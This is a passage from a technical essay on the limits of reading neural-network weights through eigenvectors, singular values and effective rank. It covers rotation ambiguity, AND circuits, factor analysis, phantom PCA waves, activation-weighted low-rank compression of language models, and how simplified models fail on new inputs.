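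$$(Rx)^T(RQR^T)(Rx) = x^TQx,$$

because RᵀR is the identity. The new network gives every rotated image the score that the old network gave the original, and its eigenvalues are the same too. But each eigenvector qᵢ has become Rqᵢ, which would usually look like static when displayed as an image. The pen strokes that Pearce and colleagues saw in their eigenvectors came from the way those eigenvectors lined up with the pixels, which the spectrum doesn't record. Anyone who knew R could undo it. In the middle of a language model, nobody knows which rotation, if any, would turn the activations into quantities with names.

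### Two features joined by AND

Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one, each standing for a feature, and suppose a layer outputs (a · x)(b · x). If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the output is 1 only when both are present, so the layer computes a logical AND. Its interaction matrix is

$$Q = \tfrac12\,(ab^T + ba^T).$$

As in the earlier example of x₁x₂, Q has rank two and eigenvalues of ½ and −½. Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two features, and neither is a feature. On the four possible inputs, the two terms of the decomposition give:

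| Features present | Term for a + b | Term for a − b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| b only | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each eigenvector responds to either feature alone. The AND appears only when the terms are added, so someone who studied the eigenvectors one at a time would miss it.

In another network, the same eigenvectors could be the features. Suppose that c = (a + b)/√2 represents evidence for something, d = (a − b)/√2 represents evidence against it, and the layer computes ½(c · x)² − ½(d · x)². The matrix and the function are the same as before, so a researcher can't determine from Q alone which description to prefer.

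The singular value decomposition doesn't single out the features either. The singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so both are ½, and because they are equal, the matrix has infinitely many SVDs. One uses a and b as its singular vectors, another uses their sum and difference, and any other perpendicular pair in the same plane also works. Software returns one of these pairs, which may not be a and b.

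If a researcher already knows that Q comes from a single product, the two weighted sums can be recovered, apart from their scale. For eigenvalues λ₊ and −λ₋ with eigenvectors q₊ and q₋, they point along

$$\sqrt{\lambda_+}\,q_+ + \sqrt{\lambda_-}\,q_- \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\lambda_+}\,q_+ - \sqrt{\lambda_-}\,q_-.$$

Even this fails for a sum of two products. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ equals (x₁ + tx₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − tx₂) for every number t, so it can be written as a sum of two products in infinitely many ways.

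### How a small model handles "not"

Pearce and colleagues found an AND of this kind in their six-layer model trained on children's stories. They studied two SAE features in the output of one bilinear layer, both of which respond to negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One, which they call the not-good feature, makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, while the other does the same for negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

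To see how the layer computes the not-good feature, they trained another SAE on the layer's input and rewrote the interaction matrix in terms of its features. Each entry then showed how strongly a pair of input features affects the output, and they examined the 15 strongest interactions. Features that make negative words more likely had strong positive interactions with features for negation. Neither kind interacted much with itself, so the layer needs both to activate the not-good feature. An input feature that makes positive words more likely interacted with negation in the opposite direction. The layer therefore does something close to multiplying "there is a negation" by "the next word would otherwise be negative". (One sentence in the paper calls the second group of features positive, apparently by mistake.)

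The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, nearly the pattern of a pure AND. Pearce and colleagues projected the input features onto the two eigenvectors and found that a sentiment feature alone activates both about equally, so their terms cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the positive eigenvector. The formula for a single product gives two weighted sums about 92 degrees apart, so negation and sentiment would be nearly perpendicular.

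The activation computed from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation across all inputs, and 0.76 across only the inputs that activated the feature. Those correlations correspond to about 44 and 58 per cent of the variance, so the two eigenvectors capture the main computation but miss much of the variation.

The spectrum showed that two directions matter most, but the researchers needed SAE features at the layer's input and output to find out what those directions were. They also checked their interpretation against directions with known meanings, such as the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good". Without these labels, they would have had one direction for "negation plus negative sentiment" and another for "negation minus negative sentiment", and it would have been hard to guess that the layer multiplies negation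 by negative sentiment.

### Features at an angle

The features in an AND can be perpendicular. When features are not perpendicular, no eigendecomposition can return all of them, even with only two features in two dimensions.

Suppose that features f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, and that a layer outputs 3(f₁ · x)² + (f₂ · x)². The eigenvalues are about 3.32 and 0.68. The first eigenvector lies about 10 degrees from f₁, so a researcher might well recognise the feature from it. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies about 40 degrees from f₂. The eigenvectors can therefore nearly match a strong feature while badly distorting a weaker one. If the features had equal weights, the first eigenvector would lie halfway between them, 30 degrees from each.

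Climate scientists face the same difficulty with principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix as the main patterns in a dataset. In *Covariance Structure of a Fluctuating Midlatitude Jet*, Monahan examines the common assumption that each pattern corresponds to a distinct physical process. He uses an idealised jet stream that can vary in strength, width and position, and derives the leading eigenvectors algebraically.

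In a simple version of the jet, wind speed follows a bell curve across latitudes. Strengthening the jet slightly adds a pattern shaped like the bell curve itself, e^{−y²/2}, where y is the distance from the centre. Widening it slightly adds a pattern shaped like y²e^{−y²/2}. The two patterns have a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, so they are about 55 degrees apart. PCA returns only perpendicular patterns, so it can't return both, even though strength and width may vary for separate reasons.

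For a bilinear layer, Pearce and colleagues suggest fitting a sparse dictionary to the layer's whole table of interactions instead of computing eigenvectors. The dictionary's directions would not have to be orthogonal.

### Eigenvalues that nearly tie

When two eigenvalues are close together, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle. A version of the Davis–Kahan theorem shows that the sine of this angle is at most twice the largest singular value of the change, divided by the gap between the eigenvector's eigenvalue and the nearest other one. If the gap is small compared with the change, this bound is too loose to be useful.

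For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

has its eigenvectors along the two axes. Replacing both zeros with 0.01 turns the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees. The same replacement in a matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal turns them by less than a tenth of a degree. Yet the change has little effect on the spectrum in either case. In the first matrix, the eigenvalues become about 1.014 and 0.986, and the stable rank falls by less than 1 per cent.

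A network retrained from a different starting point will usually have slightly different weights, even if it learns the same thing. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a researcher could therefore find quite different eigenvectors in each network and name them differently. The plane spanned by the two eigenvectors may be much more stable, because its stability depends on the gap between these two eigenvalues and the others.

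The eigenvalues in the sentiment example, 0.62 and −0.66, are almost equal in size but have opposite signs. The gap between them is therefore 1.28, so small symmetric changes to the matrix barely turn the eigenvectors. An algorithm that used only the singular values, 0.62 and 0.66, would be working with a gap of just 0.04.

### Factors and phantom waves

Psychologists have long dealt with a version of the rotation problem in factor analysis, which looks for the underlying abilities, or factors, behind the kind of test scores that Eckart and Young wrote about. The model writes the table of scores as FLᵀ plus noise, where F lists each person's level on each factor and L lists how much each test depends on each factor. For any rotation R,

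$$(FR)(LR)^T = FRR^TL^T = FL^T,$$

so the rotated factors fit the scores exactly as well.

Suppose that tests of vocabulary and grammar depend only on verbal ability, and tests of arithmetic and geometry only on numerical ability. Rotating these two factors by 45 degrees gives a general ability that raises all four scores and a second factor that raises the verbal scores and lowers the numerical ones. Both pairs of factors fit the scores equally well, so the fit doesn't determine whether people have two separate abilities, or one general ability and a leaning towards words or numbers. PCA picks one pair by taking the direction with the most variance first. If the two abilities are positively correlated, it returns the general ability and the leaning, which are the sum and difference of the two abilities, much as the eigenvectors of an AND are a sum and a difference.

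A common remedy, varimax, rotates the factors until each one has a large effect on a few tests and almost none on the rest. This often makes them easier to name, but it assumes that the real factors are sparse. SAEs rely on a similar assumption. Climate scientists also use rotations. Guilloteau, Mamalakis and colleagues apply one to a frequency-based version of PCA in *Rotated Spectral Principal Component Analysis (rsPCA) for Identifying Dynamical Modes of Variability*.

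Principal components can also show patterns that come from the smoothness of the data. Suppose each example is a bell-shaped bump on a ring, with a standard deviation of a twelfth of the ring and every position equally likely. A person would describe each example with one number, the bump's position, but PCA returns pairs of sine and cosine waves. The first three pairs account for about 99 per cent of the variance.

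The waves appear because the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them. On a ring, any covariance with this property has waves as its eigenvectors. The effective rank is low, but the waves don't correspond to any oscillation in the data.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) found that PCA can produce spurious waves in data that may be shifted in space or time, and Hanson (2024) repeats the warning in notes for software that teaches PCA. Geneticists ran into a similar problem when they interpreted gradients and waves in maps of human genetic variation as traces of particular ancient migrations. A later analysis found that the patterns resembled mathematical artefacts of PCA.

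A comparison with a random matrix of the same shape would not reveal this mistake, because independent random entries are not smooth. A better baseline would be random data with the same smoothness. The waves can still be useful. In the ring example, the first sine and cosine together give the position of the bump as an angle, although neither does alone.

### Singular vectors in language models

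The singular vectors of a trained transformer may still be meaningful. In a 2022 post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black argued that they are. They took singular vectors from GPT-2 models and listed the words and word fragments most strongly associated with each one. Many of the lists had an obvious theme. The singular values in the attention heads also seem fairly well separated, so near-ties may not be a serious problem there.

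Brown replied that he had found something similar in an image classifier, whose singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than its neurons. But he agreed that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In the image classifier, it tended to respond to the texture of fur or hair, which many kinds of animal share. If this holds generally, the top direction may be the hardest to interpret, perhaps because it is useful for many things at once.

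A list of related words shows what a direction is associated with, but not that the network uses that direction for a separate job. One could test this by removing all the directions without a clear theme and checking what the model can no longer do.

*Beyond Components*, the 2025 study of GPT-2 Small, comes closer to such a test. It applies the SVD to the matrices in every attention head and feed-forward layer and gives each singular direction a strength between 0 and 1. Training then lowers as many of these strengths as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals. In most of the matrices, activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer fill in for the parts that training turns down. The study covers three tasks:

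| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, reduced and full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say who receives something | 91% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Complete a later year | 95% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not reported |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 97% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |

The low exact-match score for years may understate the reduced model's accuracy, since any later year is a valid answer and the model may have output a different one.

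The method reproduced the model's predictions much better with the selected directions than with random directions or those with the largest singular values. So a few singular directions can support a task, but they aren't necessarily the top ones.

The researchers interpreted three directions in one head that helps work out who receives something. The largest responds to the first word of the text, whatever the task. The seventh separates people from actions. In a sentence about Jerry and Mary going to school, both names score about 2.8, while "went" and "gave" score below −4. The 28th, which someone who kept only the few largest directions would have missed, responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

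The researchers also tested for a causal effect on the pronoun task. They replaced the values along certain directions with the averages for the opposite gender and amplified the result. With enough amplification, up to 20 times the normal singular value in one test, the model switched nearly all its pronouns. The directions can therefore control the choice of pronoun, but the test doesn't show that the model relies on them to that extent at normal strength.

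The study doesn't settle whether singular vectors are the right directions to examine. Its method can strengthen or weaken singular directions but can't rotate them. The researchers acknowledge this restriction, and also say they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match meaningful subroutines. A useful control would rotate the directions within each matrix at random and then learn new strengths for them. If 9 per cent of the rotated directions worked as well, the result would provide little evidence about singular vectors in particular.

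*Small Singular Values Matter* reports that singular vectors overlap with the main directions of the activations, but this is only indirect evidence that the singular vectors are meaningful. Those main directions are principal components, so both sets of directions could mix the same features.

### Stable subspaces, unstable parts

If the individual eigenvectors are unreliable, researchers can instead interpret the whole subspace they span. Dooms and Gauderis's bilinear autoencoder takes this approach. It represents an activation x by a list of values xᵀWᵢx, each with its own symmetric matrix Wᵢ, and is trained to reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in x. Each Wᵢ is called a latent, and its leading eigenvectors span a subspace that researchers can plot.

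*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) reports that when the simplest version of its autoencoder was trained from different random starting points, the overall reconstructions were more than 99 per cent similar. Individual latents agreed less. The best one-to-one matching between the latents of autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties scored only 0.5 to 0.6. However, an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8, because its own latents overlap, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

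In a follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) again varied the sparsity penalty, this time using a newer language model, Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, but the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. They conclude that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which one people can interpret.

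This stable subspace can have up to 8,192 dimensions, too many for a person to visualize. It lies in the space of products of two activation entries, which has 524,800 dimensions because each activation has 1,024 entries. The subspace's stability means that different autoencoders preserve nearly the same information about pairs of inputs, which is a useful check on the method. But a person still has to divide the subspace into smaller parts, and those parts vary between autoencoders.

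The smaller parts can be low-dimensional, but only under the right constraint. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that could build each latent from any mixture of rank-one pieces with autoencoders limited to sparse mixtures. Five dimensions captured most latents well in the sparse version, while latents in the unrestricted version consistently had high rank. The unrestricted version also reconstructed the activations better. So the low rank came partly from the method, not just from the language model.

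Some of the resulting subspaces are easy to interpret as a whole. In one from the 2025 paper, the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. No single direction represents a circle, so a researcher who interpreted each eigenvector separately would miss it. One latent in the 2026 paper places uses of "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates "for example" and "for instance" from other uses of "for".

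The AND example also supports interpreting the subspace. Its two eigenvectors are not features, but they span the plane that contains both features. Pearce and colleagues understood the sentiment circuit by plotting labelled features in such a plane. A low effective rank helps here because it suggests how many dimensions a researcher has to examine together, provided the spectrum has a clear gap after them.

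Identifying a subspace does not show what the network computes within it. The functions (a · x)(b · x) and (a · x)² + (b · x)² use the same plane, and both have rank two. The first is nonzero only when both features are present, while the second is nonzero when either is. A researcher therefore has to report both the plane and the interaction matrix within it. Large subspaces are also less informative than small ones. The space of all activations is perfectly stable, for example, but a researcher learns nothing about the network by identifying it.

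The evidence for these subspaces is mostly visual so far. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and showed the most interesting ones, though they say that roughly half had some nonlinear structure. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to remove latents and measure the effect on the language model.

Dooms and Gauderis also published plots of the first four latents, without selecting them. In one latent, words such as "world", "global" and "international" activate one side, and "believe", "think" and "feel" activate the other. Dooms and Gauderis suspect that the two groups share a subspace but have no deeper connection in meaning.

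## What truncation throws away

When a few directions hold most of a matrix's energy, keeping only those directions reproduces the matrix's entries accurately but may not reproduce its outputs accurately. A direction with nearly all the energy may contribute almost nothing to the outputs if the inputs have only small components along it.

Suppose an interaction matrix Q has eigenvalues 10 and 1. The first direction has 100 of the 101 units of spectral energy, or 99 per cent. Suppose also that the inputs have mean zero, with a variance of 0.01 along the first eigenvector and 4 along the second. The average of (qᵢ · x)² is the variance along qᵢ, so the two terms contribute on average

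$$10 \times 0.01 = 0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 \times 4 = 4.$$

Truncating Q to rank one keeps 99 per cent of the energy and loses 98 per cent of the average output. Adding a constant would restore the average, but not the variation. If the two components are independent and normally distributed, the term that survives accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the output's variance. (The worst-case bound from earlier still holds, but here it allows an error about as large as the output itself.)

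### Weighting the error by the inputs

For linear maps there is an exact remedy. Replacing a matrix W with W′ causes an error of (W − W′)x on the input x. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs, which is their covariance matrix if their mean is zero, and write it as C = SSᵀ. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (W-W')x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((W-W')\,C\,(W-W')^T\big) = \lVert (W-W')S\rVert_F^2,$$

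where the last expression is the sum of the squared entries of (W − W′)S. The best W′ of rank k is therefore the one that makes W′S the best rank-k approximation of WS. Eckart and Young's theorem says how to find it: truncate WS to k terms, then multiply by the inverse of S. If S has no inverse because some direction never occurs in the data, adding a small constant to the diagonal of C fixes that.

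With the same inputs as before, S has 0.1 and 2 on its diagonal. If W has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, WS has 1 and 2, which reverses the order of the two directions. Plain truncation keeps the first direction and reproduces a fifth of the average squared output, while weighted truncation keeps the second and reproduces four fifths. The same substitution works for a bilinear layer, where SᵀQS replaces Q. If Q has the same entries as W, the eigenvalues of SᵀQS are 0.1 and 4.

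This method became common among researchers who compress language models. *SVD-LLM* (2024) uses the method to tie each singular value to the error caused by dropping that value, and *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) derives the trace formula above. Sinha and Fleuret (2026) explain in *AA-SVD* that plain truncation often damages these models badly because it treats all input directions alike, although activations in deep networks vary far more along some directions than others.

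The remedy has a drawback for interpretability, because the spectrum of WS depends on a sample of data as well as on the weights. Analyses that rely on SAEs have the same drawback.

### What later layers do with the error

Later layers can still greatly amplify a small error in a layer's output, or remove the effect of a large one. In the last example, suppose the later layers multiply the first output by 10 and the second by 0.1. The two directions then contribute 10 and 0.2 to the final result, so the first is again more important, and the plain spectrum's ranking is correct only by chance.

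Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *IO-SVD*, build this sensitivity into the weighting. They start from the KL divergence between the original model's next-word probabilities p and the compressed model's. If compression changes the model's output scores by a small amount δz, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta z^T\big(\mathrm{Diag}(p) - pp^T\big)\,\delta z.$$

If the scores respond linearly to the error in the layer's output, and this response is unrelated to the layer's input, the average divergence becomes ½‖T(W − W′)S‖²_F, where T measures how sensitive the predictions are to each output direction. The best W′ then comes from truncating TWS. These approximations suit small changes, so they may be inaccurate when truncation removes most of a matrix.

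They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The original model scores 5.68. ASVD, the earliest method listed, uses only the typical size of each input and ignores how inputs vary together.

| Method | What it takes into account | 80% of parameters kept | 60% | 40% |
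|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVD | Size of each input | 11.14 | 1,407 | 57,057 |
| SVD-LLM | Input covariance | 7.94 | 13.11 | 53.74 |
| Zero Sum SVD | Input covariance; drops the values that matter least to the loss | 6.74 | 11.44 | 45.17 |
| IO-SVD | Input covariance and output sensitivity; also drops values by their effect on the loss | 6.41 | 9.84 | 27.70 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of output weighting because both methods also choose how many directions to keep in each matrix. Output weighting has a small benefit when most parameters remain, but a large one when few do.

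Even the best method performs poorly at lower ranks. A rank-k version of an n × n matrix takes 2kn numbers, so keeping 60 per cent of the parameters leaves only 30 per cent of the directions. IO-SVD then multiplies perplexity by about 1.7 on WikiText-2, but by about 3.5 on the Penn Treebank and 3.7 on C4, two other collections of text. Part of the reason for the difference could be that a covariance measured on one kind of text may suit another kind poorly.

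Truncating one layer also changes the inputs to the next. Sinha and Fleuret therefore choose the compressed matrix W′ to minimise ‖WX − W′X′‖²_F, where W is the original matrix, X is the table of inputs the layer received in the original network, and X′ is the table it receives after the earlier layers are compressed. W′ then approximates the layer's original output using the inputs it will actually receive. To find W′, they first find the best linear prediction of the original output from the new inputs, then truncate it. Afterwards, they adjust all the matrices in a transformer block together, because small errors in separate matrices can add up to a large one.

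*GA-SVD* (2026) takes this further by measuring output sensitivity on text that the compressed model generates. It therefore has to compress the model once with *SVD-LLM*'s weighting to collect the statistics for a second compression. A truncation's accuracy depends on the data, the later layers and the other truncations, and a single matrix's singular values contain no information about these.

### Most of the energy, chance accuracy

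*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports an extreme gap between energy and function. Xu trained transformers to do three tasks at once with two whole numbers: add them, multiply them, and add their squares, each modulo 97. The tasks shared the transformer layers (the trunk), and each had its own output matrix (a head). Xu trained 15 networks, using three sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, and five strengths of weight decay. Training used half of the 9,409 possible pairs, and every network averaged more than 97 per cent accuracy on the other half.

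For each matrix in the trunk, Xu subtracted the initial weights from the final ones, truncated this change, and added it back to the initial weights. The heads and the number embeddings kept their final values. At rank 50 the truncated changes held about 88 per cent of the energy, yet Xu reports that accuracy stayed at chance, which is about 1 per cent, and began to recover only around rank 80 to 100. At rank 64 the results varied widely with weight decay:

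| Network and weight decay | Each matrix at rank 64 | 3 directions of the training path | 5 directions of the training path | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.1 | 67.3% | 84.5% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| Small, 1.0 | 3.5% | 84.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Medium, 0.1 | 86.9% | 86.3% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Medium, 1.0 | 3.3% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Large, 0.1 | 74.2% | 92.3% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| Large, 1.0 | 8.2% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

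Recovery at rank 80 to 100 therefore fits the networks with strong weight decay better than those with weak decay. Spectral entropy was about the same in every case, so entropy-based effective rank could not have predicted which networks would withstand truncation. The heads were much easier to compress. Truncating them to rank 64 left accuracy above 99 per cent.

Xu concludes that the information the tasks need is in the last 12 per cent of the energy. But the result may have another explanation, because Xu truncated the change in the weights rather than the final weights. The training algorithm, AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the small network with the strongest decay, about 25,000 steps at Xu's settings would shrink the direct contribution of the initial weights by a factor of e²⁵, to practically nothing. The change therefore includes subtracting nearly all of the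 random matrix that training started from. Even if the final matrix had rank one, the change would have full rank, and truncating it would leave part of the random matrix in the network.

The reported spectra fit this explanation. On average, about half of the directions held 90 per cent of the energy, and 77 to 80 per cent of the directions held 99 per cent. For a large square random matrix, the corresponding figures are 51 and 77 per cent. Leftover noise might also explain why strong weight decay made truncation more harmful, since weight decay usually leaves smaller final weights for the noise to disturb. Truncating the final weights themselves would be a simple test. Until someone does that, the experiment is good evidence that energy can be a poor guide to function, but weaker evidence that the trained algorithm needs a high rank.

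The training-path columns come from a different decomposition. Xu saved copies of the network during training, wrote each as one long list of numbers, subtracted the initial weights and applied the SVD to the resulting table. Projecting the total weight change onto the first three to five directions restored most of the accuracy in nearly every network.

Part of that success comes from the method itself. The path ends at the final weights, so a single direction from start to finish would restore the network perfectly, whatever it had learned. The path's leading directions may not include that exact one, but they describe a path that ends at those weights. Each direction also has an entry for every parameter, so five directions take up five times as much space as the network. Xu calls this description "dramatically compact", which is true only if the directions aren't counted. Computing them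 also requires copies of the network saved during training, as Xu acknowledges.

Xu also tried a joint SVD, writing each trunk matrix as one row of a larger table. At half rank, accuracy was between 1 and 11 per cent. This failure means little, because the table would have low rank only if some of the network's matrices were weighted sums of the others, and there was no reason to expect that.

Directions chosen by their effect on a task separated the three tasks better than the path directions did. Removing ten directions picked from the gradients for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by at most one point. Removing any one of the first three path directions ruined performance on all three tasks.

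### A low-rank map that isn't a truncation

If truncation fails, a good low-rank substitute may still exist. Let W have 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and suppose every input has the form (t, t). The correct output is (2t, t). Truncation to rank one gives (2t, 0). But the matrix

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

also has rank one and gives the correct output every time. By Eckart and Young's measure it is a worse approximation, with a squared distance of 2.5 from W, compared with 1 for the truncation. It works because it only has to match W on inputs that occur.

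In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses on GPT-2 Small. A lens maps the activations at some point inside a model to a next-word prediction, using the model's own output layer. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged, so the part it learns is its difference from the identity. In a full-rank lens, this difference was not close to low rank. Its best rank-64 approximation kept 59 per cent of the energy, and using that approximation raised the KL divergence from the model's final predictions by 54 per cent at the last layer.

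A lens restricted to rank 64 from the start came within 7 per cent of the full-rank lens, a smaller gap than the variation between full-rank lenses trained from different random seeds. The large singular values mattered, since the truncated lens did far better than a projection onto 64 random directions, which raised the divergence more than tenfold.

Pettyjohn and colleagues extend the explanation from the small example. Two lenses need to agree only on activations the model produces, and even there they can differ in ways that don't change the output layer's result. Their test used plain truncation, and covariance-weighted truncation might have come closer.

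The last layer is also the easiest. The divergence averaged 0.600 across all 12 layers for lenses trained at rank 64 and 0.543 for full-rank lenses. At the earliest layer, the two kinds of lens gave the same most likely next word only 57 per cent of the time.

They describe the lens trained at rank 64 as a distinct solution, not a compressed copy of the dense one. As with the converted TinyLlama, an explanation of the replacement may therefore not apply to the original, even if both are equally accurate on familiar inputs. In the small example, the input (1, −1) gives (2, −1) under W and (0, 0) under W′.

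### Substitutes that fail on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for this kind of failure in trained transformers. The first task was to close brackets correctly in long strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used that depth to find the bracket that still needed closing.

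They simplified the second layer by collecting its query and key vectors (which an attention head compares) on 1,000 training strings, applying the SVD, and projecting the vectors onto the top few directions. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network gave nearly the same predictions as the full one when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the full network was still almost always right, but the simplified one often gave different answers.

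Both the full network and a version with eight dimensions did worse on strings nested more than 10 deep. The full network got about 75 per cent of these right. The eight-dimension version made similar mistakes at shallow depths, but failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the full network succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the leading directions encode coarse facts, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but omit the finer distinctions necessary for unfamiliar strings.

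These directions came from an SVD of activations, so they already reflected which inputs occur in training. Covariance weighting also depends on the sampled inputs, so it doesn't protect against new ones. It gives little weight to directions that are rare in the sample, and new inputs may activate those directions.

Simplifying can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification, which used no data and sent all of a head's attention to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original well on new patterns of brackets, but it was slightly more accurate on the deeper strings, so it overstated how well the original generalised.

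The same problem appeared in somewhat larger, four-layer networks trained on Java functions to complete code. Friedman and colleagues reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases the original network got right. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that helps to repeat names from earlier in the code. When it kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, predictions of repeated names matched the original network's 75 per cent of the time on Java and as little as 61 per cent on an unseen language.

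There was no such gap on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap was small for predicting spaces and keywords. Low-dimensional summaries may therefore be safest where many local clues suggest the same answer, and least safe where a network follows a precise rule. All these networks were small, and reducing the dimension of several heads at once might have done more damage.

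### Hard features can occupy little variance

The leading directions miss important features partly because networks don't give equally important features equal variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on 32 yes-or-no inputs to report two unrelated facts. One was easy, the value of a single input, and the other was hard, whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes". The networks learned to report both perfectly on new examples.

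Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the layer just before the output, the easy fact accounted for over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5 per cent. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network's answers on the easy fact were still perfect. Its answers on the hard one were no better than guessing unless they kept at least four.

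The network has only two outputs, which depend on at most two directions in that layer. Keeping only those directions would preserve the outputs exactly, but the two directions with the most variance are different ones.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the low-variance direction, which represents the hard fact, affects the network's answers. Shifting the activations along this direction flipped the answer about the hard fact without changing the answer about the easy fact, unless the shift was extremely large. Flipping the hard fact's answer also took a smaller shift than flipping the easy fact's answer. A low-variance direction can be especially sensitive because small differences along it determine the output.

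The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a complicated feature in more ways than a simple one, which can spread the feature's variance over several directions. Features present in a tenth of the examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

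The bias toward easy features isn't universal. Some image networks with residual connections gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn. The small networks eventually gave slightly more variance to the hard feature when trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout (switching off random units during training). So a researcher can't correct for the bias by assuming complicated features always come last in the spectrum. Ignoring variance wouldn't help either, since many low-variance directions are noise.

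Researchers usually check whether a direction matters by changing the activations. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that researchers tend to test directions they have already found with PCA or a similar method, so they can confirm that those directions matter and still miss others. The paper recommends describing everything the system does and tracing each behaviour to its cause. For a truncated network, this means scoring each ability separately. With two principal components, the network above would average 75 per cent over its two questions, which could be mistaken for moderate damage to both.

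## Simple computations with high effective rank

A matrix can have the highest effective rank its size allows and still take only one sentence to explain. The identity matrix used to compute squared length was one example. Addition modulo 97, a task that small networks learn well, is a more useful example because matrices of very low rank can also produce the same answers.

### One rule, rank 97

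Addition modulo 97 can be written as a set of 97 × 97 tables, one for each possible answer k, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 96. The table for k has a 1 in row i, column j if i + j leaves the remainder k when divided by 97, and a 0 everywhere else. Every row and every column contains exactly one 1, so the table is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of any vector it multiplies. Reordering doesn't change a vector's length, so all 97 singular values equal 1.

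One short rule describes the whole table, which has a 1 where the two numbers add up to k, modulo 97, and 0 elsewhere. Yet its effective rank is 97 by the entropy measure, the participation ratio and the stable rank. Truncation also works badly, because each direction holds 1/97 of the energy, so keeping 90 per cent takes 88 directions.

Shuffling the columns at random would leave every singular value at 1, but you could then describe the table only by listing where the 1s are. A simple rule and 97 arbitrary facts can therefore have the same high effective rank.

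### The same answers with rank two

A network could instead score each answer k with

$$s_k(i,j) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(i+j-k)}{97}\right),$$

where the frequency f is any whole number from 1 to 48. This turns each number into an angle, as on a clock with 97 hours. The score is 1 if i + j equals k modulo 97 and lower otherwise, so the right answer always wins. With θᵢ = 2πfi/97, the formula becomes

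$$s_k(i,j) = \cos\theta_i\,\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) - \sin\theta_i\,\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k).$$

Each term is a column times a row, so the table for each k has rank two. Its two singular values are both 48.5, so the same three measures give 2. The same input-output behaviour can therefore have rank 2 or 97, depending on the implementation.

In the low-rank version, the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/97), or about 0.998, which is only about 0.002 below the right answer. For softmax to give the right answer a probability of 99 per cent, the network would have to multiply these scores by about 2,500, compared with about 9 for the permutation matrices. After that softmax, the table of probabilities for each k is almost a permutation matrix, with a stable rank of about 95. A researcher could therefore get a stable rank of 2 or 95 for the same network, depending on whether they measured before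 or after the softmax.

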